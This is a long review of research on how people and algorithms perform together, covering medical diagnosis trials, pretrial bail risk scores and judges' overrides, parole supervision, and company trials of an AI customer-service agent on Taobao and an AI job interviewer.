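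Medical diagnosis has some of the clearest individual experiments. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model, GPT-4, as well as their usual resources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Margondai and colleagues.

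The physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it did much better than they did. But the cases were written summaries, so GPT-4 did not have to gather the facts by questioning or examining a patient.

A second trial by Goh's group, on managing patients' care, was more encouraging. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, though they took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). But they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

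A more structured process seems to help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT system each made a diagnosis. The system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI's diagnosis came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

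The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score for either way of working together. The trial therefore provides good evidence that people do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but no evidence that people and AI together do better than the AI alone (synergy).

### Explanations and confidence displays

Showing people the AI's reasons or how sure it is, to help them tell good advice from bad, made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. The average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. It was −0.12 with confidence displays and −0.29 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers should spend less effort on these features and more on how people and AI divide the work.

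The 2026 update is more favourable to explanations, as people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. A larger improvement over people working alone also doesn't show that reviewers got better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

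Experiments with deliberately bad advice test this more directly. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI, which made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. *AI Consilium* reports that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Citations may not stop people from relying on a language model's wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions on skin conditions with help from a language model that cited its sources. The researchers did not tell them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on false answers.

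*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which physicians diagnosed radiology cases with advice in several formats. The format affected the results greatly. A model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Better advice can also make people less careful. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed CVs with the help of AI. Those with the higher-quality AI examined the CVs less carefully and made worse assessments than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect. This result gives some support to the "dominance trap", the idea that a strong AI discourages people from stepping in.

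### Letting people adjust the answer

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested what happens when people can change a prediction instead of only accepting it. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict American high school students' percentiles on a national maths test. Participants saw 20 student profiles, each with nine facts such as the family's socioeconomic status and the student's favourite subject. More accurate predictions earned more money.

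Before each group of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two predictions for a profile never differed by more than two percentiles, so participants received almost the same advice whichever they chose.

The prediction was final for 108 randomly chosen participants, while the other 184 could adjust it. 40% of the time, the second group received a prediction from the source they had not chosen. This let the researchers compare how well people corrected each source, and people were no better at correcting the one they preferred.

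Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when its prediction was final. Letting them adjust the prediction raised that share by 7 percentage points. Participants who could make adjustments were more confident in their predictions, but their average error was slightly higher, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

The increase of 0.6 percentiles is small and covers predictions from both the algorithm and another person. Participants changed 63% of the predictions, so rubber-stamping doesn't explain the increase. They were as likely to change the algorithm's predictions as the other person's, but they made smaller changes to the algorithm's, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as automation bias.

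The results for large errors look more worrying. Participants changed 60% of the least accurate quarter of predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. When they changed one of these, they adjusted it by an average of 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the other predictions. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

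The task made it very hard for participants to succeed. A prediction was badly wrong when a student had done much better or worse than the profile suggested, and participants had only the profile to go on. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence against reviewers who have other information, such as a teacher who knew the student.

"Uptake" here means only that participants chose a source of predictions about someone else, not that they accepted an automated decision about themselves.

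### Dividing the work

People and AI can also do different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis fixed such a division in advance:

- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback to an AI system, which then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for the therapists alone.
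- An AI system classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, against 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- An AI system summarised online posts and people edited the summaries. These scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than summaries that people wrote from scratch (5.8).

Two of the three found synergy, which is promising but far too little evidence to generalise from. In the 2026 update, a division of labour was associated with better results on both measures, though Vaccaro and colleagues stress that these comparisons can't establish cause.

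Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had much less success with a form of escalation in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and over 420 online participants the same questions, on subjects ranging from science to spotting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of the participants 49.9%. A system that chose between the two answers according to their confidence was right 69.3% of the time, only 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

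People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have given about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence did not help identify those questions, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised the participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting the AI's correct answers, and the improvement was not significant where the AI was wrong.

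Splitting the questions into parts and giving people the parts the AI was unsure of worked better for some tasks. For example, it raised accuracy by 25 points on difficult reading comprehension questions, but did not improve it on deception questions, where the evidence may be spread across the whole conversation.

### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a method they call a hybrid confirmation tree, in which people never see the AI's answer. A person and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person judges the case and settles it. The AI never decides a case by itself, because at least one person has independently chosen every final answer.

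The separate judgments were more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten existing datasets compared, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points. The datasets contain over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest.

The gain came from avoiding people's reluctance to change their minds. With ordinary advice, people who started with the wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time. A tiebreaker, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right.

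When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people receiving advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Tiebreaking still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It would be a poor choice for an organisation mainly concerned with catching the AI's mistakes.

A simple formula shows when it should work. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all three make their errors independently. The accuracy of the final decision is then

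ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but the first person and the tiebreaker are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the combined decision is right about 83% of the time, which is better than a person or the AI alone.

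Rearranging the formula shows that the procedure beats the AI alone only if

(h/(1 − h))² > a/(1 − a)

If people are right 70% of the time, the organisation would get more accurate decisions by leaving them out once the AI is more than about 84% accurate. If people are right 80% of the time, that limit is about 94%. The real limits are probably lower, because the tiebreakers' 47% suggests that people and AI tend to find the same cases hard.

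The datasets fit this reasoning. Where ordinary advice had produced worse results than the AI alone, the separate judgments that Berger and colleagues simulated narrowed the gap but did not beat the AI.

They also compared the procedure with 16 versions of advice that included explanations. It was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. Those three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People alone were right 51% of the time, which is close to guessing, so they had little to contribute as tiebreakers.

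The more accurate procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas ordinary advice always used only one person. Some of the gain may therefore come from having another opinion. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for the tiebreaks, where they make the most difference. Even high performers gained 5.6 points over ordinary advice when the tiebreaker was also a high performer, but they lost 2.9 points when the tiebreaker was a low performer.

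Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure by pairing the answers of people who had judged the same cases without AI, so nobody has yet worked under it in these tests. A real tiebreaker would know that each case was disputed and would see one difficult case after another, which might change how she judged them.

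## What records show about people overruling algorithms

Most participants in the laboratory experiments had only the facts that the software had. Judges deciding bail often know more, such as whether a defendant has a mental illness. Court records also show what many of the defendants did after the bail decision.

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or face another arrest, along with a recommendation that the judge can override. Judges made the final decisions in all the courts discussed here, so researchers estimated what would have happened if the score alone had determined the outcome.

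### The outcomes nobody sees

When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have missed court or committed a new crime if released, a problem called selective outcomes.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15%) miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also release 80, but it would detain ten of the people she released and release ten she detained. Four of the ten it would detain were among the 12, so it would have avoided those four cases. Nobody knows how the ten people she detained would have behaved if released. If all of them had behaved well, the algorithm's rate would have been 10%, and if none had, 22.5%. The judge's 15% lies between the two, so we can't tell from the records whether she did better or worse than the algorithm.

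Looking at released defendants with similar records doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may have detained the others for a reason that isn't in any file.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) got around this problem by comparing many judges. Their working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, later published in the Review of Economic Studies, covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Under best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, as in the example above, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

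The city's algorithm is a simple points system based on age, criminal history and current charges. It recommends detention when a defendant has the highest score for risk of a new arrest, which happens in about 16% of cases. Judges also get a report with facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as whether the defendant is homeless and any warnings from a pretrial officer. They usually decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and generally lasts less than five minutes.

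Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. The researchers counted people who did not pay their bail as detained.

Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. A judge may therefore override the algorithm because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second reason has anything to do with skill at prediction, so the method holds leniency fixed:

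1. Estimate what would happen if the court released everyone up to a given risk score. Judges work in shifts, so those on comparable shifts see similar defendants, almost as if by lottery. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share of these defendants she released against the misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line estimates the misconduct rate with nobody in jail.
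2. Repeat this for many risk scores. This gives the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at every release rate that the judges used.
3. Subtract the algorithm's misconduct rate from each judge's at the same release rate. A positive difference means that her overrides made decisions less accurate. The researchers then estimated the share of judges with a positive difference, allowing for chance variation among judges with few cases.

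For example, a court that followed every one of the algorithm's recommendations would have released 84.5% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who released 84.5% and had a misconduct rate of 16% would be 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. If she had only moved the cut-off and kept the algorithm's ranking of defendants, the difference would be zero.

Few judges release everyone, so the method depends on extending the line correctly. As a check, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

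### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

In the main estimate by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. Automating the decisions would have prevented an estimated 300 pretrial offences a year without increasing the number of people detained.

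Most judges' overrides were also no better than random. Releasing defendants by lottery would have led to a misconduct rate of about 14.7% at any release rate, because a lottery doesn't change the mix of defendants. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than that. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 97%.

The misconduct rate among the defendants whom judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for releasing everyone. Releasing everyone would still have increased the total amount of misconduct. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 missed court or were arrested again. If judges had released all 100, the number would have been nearly 15.

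These figures imply that the 17 people in jail would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, so judges detained, on average, people who were less risky than those they released. The 9% is very rough, because a one-point error in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

Judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates, so the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. On that measure, 91% of judges still did worse than the city's algorithm, and the results were similar for violent offences alone. The share rose to 95% when judges were compared with a more sophisticated algorithm.

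### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They also tended to be fairer, meaning they had a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. About a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and those judges were more likely to be among the accurate ones.

The differences in accuracy tended to persist, so they were not just luck. If a judge's misconduct rate was one point higher than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases, it was on average about 0.7 points higher in the second half.

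To see what set the better judges apart, the researchers split the 62 into a stronger and a weaker group. They put a judge in the stronger group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This threshold is generous, so the stronger group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The difference in their results seems to come from how they used facts outside the algorithm's data. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's data. The stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, so the additional facts were helping them, as in a broken-leg case. The weaker judges did worse than the model that imitated them.

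The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to the pretrial officers' warnings, which did. In a survey of 28 of the judges, those in the stronger group put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race.

News of a serious crime also affected the groups differently. When police arrested someone on pretrial release for a homicide or other serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the stricter decisions did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate.

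The stronger judges used money bail less. They were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision. Treatment and supervision may themselves prevent misconduct, so part of these judges' advantage may come from helping defendants rather than from predicting what they would do.

A court would find it hard to let only its best judges override the algorithm, because they are difficult to identify. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict which judges were stronger. The only statistically significant difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show who was good. Angelova and colleagues suggest instead adding to the algorithm the facts that the stronger judges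 used. A court could also give judges regular feedback on what happened to the people they released.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were less favourable to the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the trial to compare decisions by a judge alone, a judge with a risk score, and the score alone. The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

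The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors covering age and criminal history. It came with a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without a deposit. A judge made every decision but saw the PSA in about half the cases, which the researchers chose at random.

Random assignment avoids the problem of selective outcomes when comparing judges with and without the score. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges give signature bonds to 60 of those 75 without the PSA and 63 with it, they impose unnecessary cash bail on 15 people without it and 12 with it. Researchers can't observe the 75, but it must be about the same in both groups because people were assigned to them at random. They can observe the 60 and the 63, so they can calculate that unnecessary cash bail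 fell by three people per 100.

In the trial, judges who were not shown the PSA disagreed with its recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Showing them the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how often they were wrong. They imposed about as much unnecessary cash bail as they did without it, and released about as many people who were later arrested again.

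The PSA score alone didn't decide any defendant's case in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range of results it might have produced. They knew what happened to people on signature bonds, but not what people given cash bail would have done without it. Even at the end of the range most favourable to the PSA, using the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The two generally didn't differ significantly in how many people would have been released and then arrested again.

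Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each mistake is. Across the whole sample, the evidence clearly favours the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime. At lower ratios, including when the two mistakes are equally bad, it is inconclusive. It did not favour the PSA alone at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

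The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older open-source language model, and asked it to decide whether to impose cash bail. It also imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. Showing judges the PSA only when it gave a defendant high scores on every risk would have reduced the overall error rate by about one percentage point.

Before the trial's final results were in, Dane County announced in an official memo that from January 2020 the court would have the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The county's Community Justice Council heard the trial's results four years later, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

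### Why the two bail studies can both be right

| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855, from a mid-Atlantic city | 1,891 first arrests, from Dane County |
| Tool | The city's own points system | The Public Safety Assessment |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Main outcome | Missed court or new arrest | New arrest |
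| Cut-off for the algorithm alone | Adjusted to match each judge's release rate | The tool's own recommendation |
| Result for the algorithm alone | More accurate than 90% of judges | More unnecessary cash bail than the judge |

The most important difference between the studies is how they treated the algorithm's cut-off. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers tested whether the algorithm ranked defendants better than the judge did, after removing any effect of its being stricter or more lenient. In the Dane County study, the PSA's strictness counted against it.

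An algorithm can rank people perfectly by risk and still make more mistakes than a judge. Suppose that 25 of 100 defendants would commit a new crime. A judge imposes cash bail on 20 people, 8 of whom would commit one. She makes 12 mistakes by imposing bail and 17 by not imposing it, for a total of 29. The algorithm ranks all 25 at the top, but its cut-off is set so that the top 60 get bail. It therefore makes 35 mistakes, all by imposing bail. If it imposed bail on only 20 people, as the judge did, it would make 5 mistakes.

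Automating bail in Dane County with the PSA's existing cut-off might therefore have been a mistake, even if the PSA ranked defendants well. A different cut-off might have fixed the problem, but a comparison of the PSA's existing recommendations can't show whether it would have.

The mid-Atlantic study also depends on stronger assumptions than the Dane County comparison. It gives a precise estimate by extending a line beyond much of the data, while the Dane County comparison relies on random assignment and gives a wide range of possible answers. The Dane County results are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

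The wider research comparing algorithms with people also has mixed results, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*. The tools themselves are only moderately accurate, which leaves plenty of room for a well-informed judge to do better. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of how well a tool separates risky defendants from safe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

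### When a recommendation changes decisions

An algorithm's recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving her new information about the defendant. Albright (2025) tested this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using about 131,000 cases from Kentucky. The state has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*.

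Pretrial officers in Kentucky calculated a risk score from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by phone whether the defendant was low risk (0–5), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14–24). In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the score. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

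With the recommendation in place, lenient bail, meaning release without having to post money, became about 15 percentage points more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. That was an increase of about half from the earlier rate of 31%. The risk levels were already available to judges, which suggests that the algorithm did more than inform them.

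Some of the increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some judges may have learned a defendant's risk level only because of this requirement. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Defendants who scored 13 and 14 were similar, but after June 2011 only a score of 13 came with a recommendation for lenient bail.

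Crossing that line changed the rate of lenient bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 points after it, so the recommendation added at most 6.2 points. Albright then used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, to estimate that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation added at least 4.6 points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, so adding 4.6 to 6.2 points raised the rate by 30–40% in these marginal cases.

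Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need an algorithm to identify such defendants as low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The proposed explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge can expect for a mistake. The public can see her error if she releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a person she detained would have behaved well. This gives judges a reason to be strict. A recommendation to release lets a judge share the blame with the legislature.

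In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

m·B > j·D

where m is the chance of misconduct if she doesn't require money, B is the blame she would face for it, j is the chance that the defendant will stay in jail if she does require money, and D is the cost to her of keeping someone there. Suppose that j is 50%, D is 1 and B is 5. She will require money from anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%, although her opinion of the defendant is the same.

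Anecdotes support this explanation. Judges in New York have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a defendant released on low bail committed a deadly crime, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had gone against the risk assessment.

The Kentucky data fit the explanation but don't rule out others. Judges may have thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The study also measured judges' decisions rather than what defendants did afterwards, so it can't show whether the more lenient decisions were better.

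The legislature set the cut-off at a score of 14, so about 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, although judges had been giving lenient bail to only 32%. A cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The people who set a cut-off can therefore influence thousands of decisions without judging any of the cases themselves.

Albright cites a study by Hausman, who found that release rates from immigration detention fell by half after the US immigration enforcement agency removed release recommendations from its algorithm. The agency changed the algorithm's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not have been the only cause.

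Effects on detention have often been smaller or short-lived. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. One possible reason for the small effect is that some people who no longer had to post bail money could have paid it anyway. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that a new risk assessment in a Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect did not last beyond two months.

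### Overrides in hiring, medicine and parole

A 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees. This suggests that their overrides did harm on average, although some may have been right.

Studies of medical guidelines offer similar evidence. Guidelines are usually simpler than algorithms, but they also give a standard answer for each type of patient. Abaluck and colleagues found that doctors treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, mostly had no measurable justification for departing from the guidelines, and many of their decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, possibly because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit.

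Parole records from Georgia give some evidence of when overrides help. The state's algorithm scores each person leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision, but parole officers can choose a different level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between levels. Officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941.

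Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the people under closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, 63% of those under lighter supervision and 62% of those for whom officers followed the recommendation. These groups already differed before the supervision began. For example, people moved to closer supervision had fewer past arrests for drugs but more for violence. Assamidanov and Powell therefore used differences between officers, whom they treated as randomly assigned, to estimate the effect of the overrides themselves. They found that moving people to closer supervision reduced new arrests, while moving them to lighter supervision had no significant effect.

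The results for closer supervision don't necessarily show that officers were better than the algorithm at spotting risky people. Supervision is meant to prevent crime, so it might have reduced arrests just as much for people chosen at random. Closer supervision also takes officers' time, which the algorithm's recommendations were partly designed to save. Powell worked for the Georgia department that supervises parolees, so the researchers had good access to its data, but the study was not fully independent.

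The overrides to lighter supervision are arguably better evidence of good judgment, because they saved officers time without a detectable increase in arrests. But officers made relatively few of these overrides, so the study could have missed a small increase.

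## Company trials of AI handling customers and job applicants

The judges and parole officers in those records did their own work and consulted an algorithm. Some companies have instead given AI the work itself, such as talking to a customer or interviewing a job applicant, and kept people to supervise it or make a decision afterwards. Two large randomised trials measured the results. There is much less evidence on AI agents that act without anyone's approval, and most of it comes from companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

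### Customer service on Taobao

In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao, its main online marketplace, in an experiment covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

The agent, built on a large language model, could hold a whole conversation and take the steps needed to resolve a customer's problem. Alibaba let it handle only standard problems. Chats about these problems, called "eligible" chats, made up less than 10% of chat volume at the time and 5.8% of the chats in the experiment, so the trial can't show what would happen if AI handled most customers.

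Every eligible chat also had a human supervisor who could watch it and take over from the AI. Workers had about three chats open at once and couldn't follow them all closely, so a monitoring algorithm escalated chats that showed signs of trouble to the supervisor.

For the first two weeks of August, people handled every chat. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly assigned workers supervised the agent on eligible chats and handled the rest themselves, while the other 345 carried on as before. The researchers compared how much each group's results changed between the two periods.

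| Effect of introducing the agent | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Customer contacts Taobao again within seven days | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.41 | +0.09 | No clear change |

Wang and colleagues give 16.8% for the first figure because they read a change in the logarithm of duration directly as a percentage. The duration percentages here are converted from the logarithmic changes, which makes little difference for small changes but a lot for some of the larger ones below.

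Eligible chats became shorter, and customers liked them less. The agent may also have left slightly more problems unsolved. Across the whole experiment, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week, and the estimated increase for eligible chats was 2.3 percentage points. This increase could be due to chance, although it was statistically significant when the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day.

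### When supervisors took over

The agent handled 11,069 chats, and workers took over from it in 65% of them. To see when taking over helped, Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a worker had handled entirely without the agent.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm escalated a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
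| Algorithm escalated a frustrated or doubtful customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3 points | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Having a person take over worked well after technical failures, when a customer needed something the AI agent couldn't do. These customers were as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, and no more likely to come back, but their chats were longer.

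Rescue worked much less well once customers had grown angry, partly because the algorithm usually escalated these chats late, after a long and fruitless exchange with the agent. It spotted technical problems much earlier, when customers were still fairly patient.

Supervisors also seem to have made less effort with angry customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over these chats, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. They also asked for less information and offered fewer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy, according to a language model's ratings of their messages. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers give up when a chat looks beyond repair, and compare this with learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying when they believe they can't affect the outcome.

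The difference in effort is small, about one message in ten, so it probably explains only a little of the fall in ratings. Pay may have contributed to the difference in effort. Alibaba paid workers for eligible chats by volume, and Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus only for the other chats, so a supervisor may have had little to gain from a long attempt to win back an angry customer.

These comparisons are also weaker than the main results, because chats weren't randomly assigned to the types of escalation. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but they couldn't know which customers in the comparison group would have become angry with the agent. Some people who lost patience with it would have lost patience with a person too, so the figures for angry customers probably exaggerate the harm the agent did.

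Early intervention looks promising. When supervisors stepped in before the algorithm did, chats were only 10% longer than usual, and repeat contacts fell by about 3 points, although the evidence for that fall is weak. Ratings still dropped, but by only a little over half as much as for angry customers. Supervisors made about as much effort in these chats as after technical escalations, so Wang and colleagues think the main advantage was acting sooner rather than on their own initiative. However, the supervisors chose which chats to enter, and these included technical problems as well as unhappy customers, so some may have been easier to put right.

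The chats in which nobody stepped in are arguably the most worrying. They should have been the easiest, since the algorithm did not flag them and the supervisor saw no reason to intervene. Yet their ratings fell by 0.86 points, accounting for more than 60% of the total fall in ratings implied by the table. Repeat contacts did not rise, so the agent seems to have solved these customers' problems about as often as a person would have. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the way it communicated.

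### Better service in the other chats

Workers with the agent also did slightly better in the chats it did not handle. Those chats became 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. The workers switched away from them less often, spending about six seconds less per chat on other things, out of an average of more than three and a half minutes.

That improvement is small, but it applied to about 94% of chats. It more than made up for the large fall in ratings in the other 6%, so the overall rating did not drop. An evaluation of only the chats the agent handled would have missed this benefit.

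The balance could change if Alibaba gave the agent more work. If s is the share of chats that are eligible and both effects stay the same, the average rating changes by

0.091(1 − s) − 0.412s

This is positive at 5.8% but becomes negative once s exceeds about 18%. The effects would probably change, because workers relieved of more chats could give the rest more attention, and a later agent might annoy fewer people. But a company can't assume that a result from such a small share of chats will hold for a larger one.

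Wang and colleagues consider whether some workers should only supervise. These specialists might notice frustration earlier. But they would spend their days with people the AI agent had already annoyed, and might gradually lose the skills needed to help them. The other chats would no longer benefit from workers having more time for them.

Alibaba began introducing the agent for all workers on 1 September 2024, the day after the experiment ended.

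### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

In the second trial, Jabarian and Henkel (2026, *Voice AI in Firms*) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, to study about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. AI replaced the human interviewer, but people still made every hiring decision.

Most of the detailed figures come from Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms*. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 of them eligible. The trial randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to be interviewed by an AI voice agent and 13,557 by a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose either.

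Each application then went through the same steps:

1. The AI or the recruiter interviewed the applicant, by phone or at a recruitment site. Both followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. The AI disclosed at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision.
2. The applicant took a standardised test of language and analytical skills.
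3. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores, then decided whether to offer a job. If a recruiter had conducted the interview, the same recruiter made the decision.

The process included an automated step that the trial did not test. This step scored online applicants on how much detail they had given, and those below a threshold never reached an interview.

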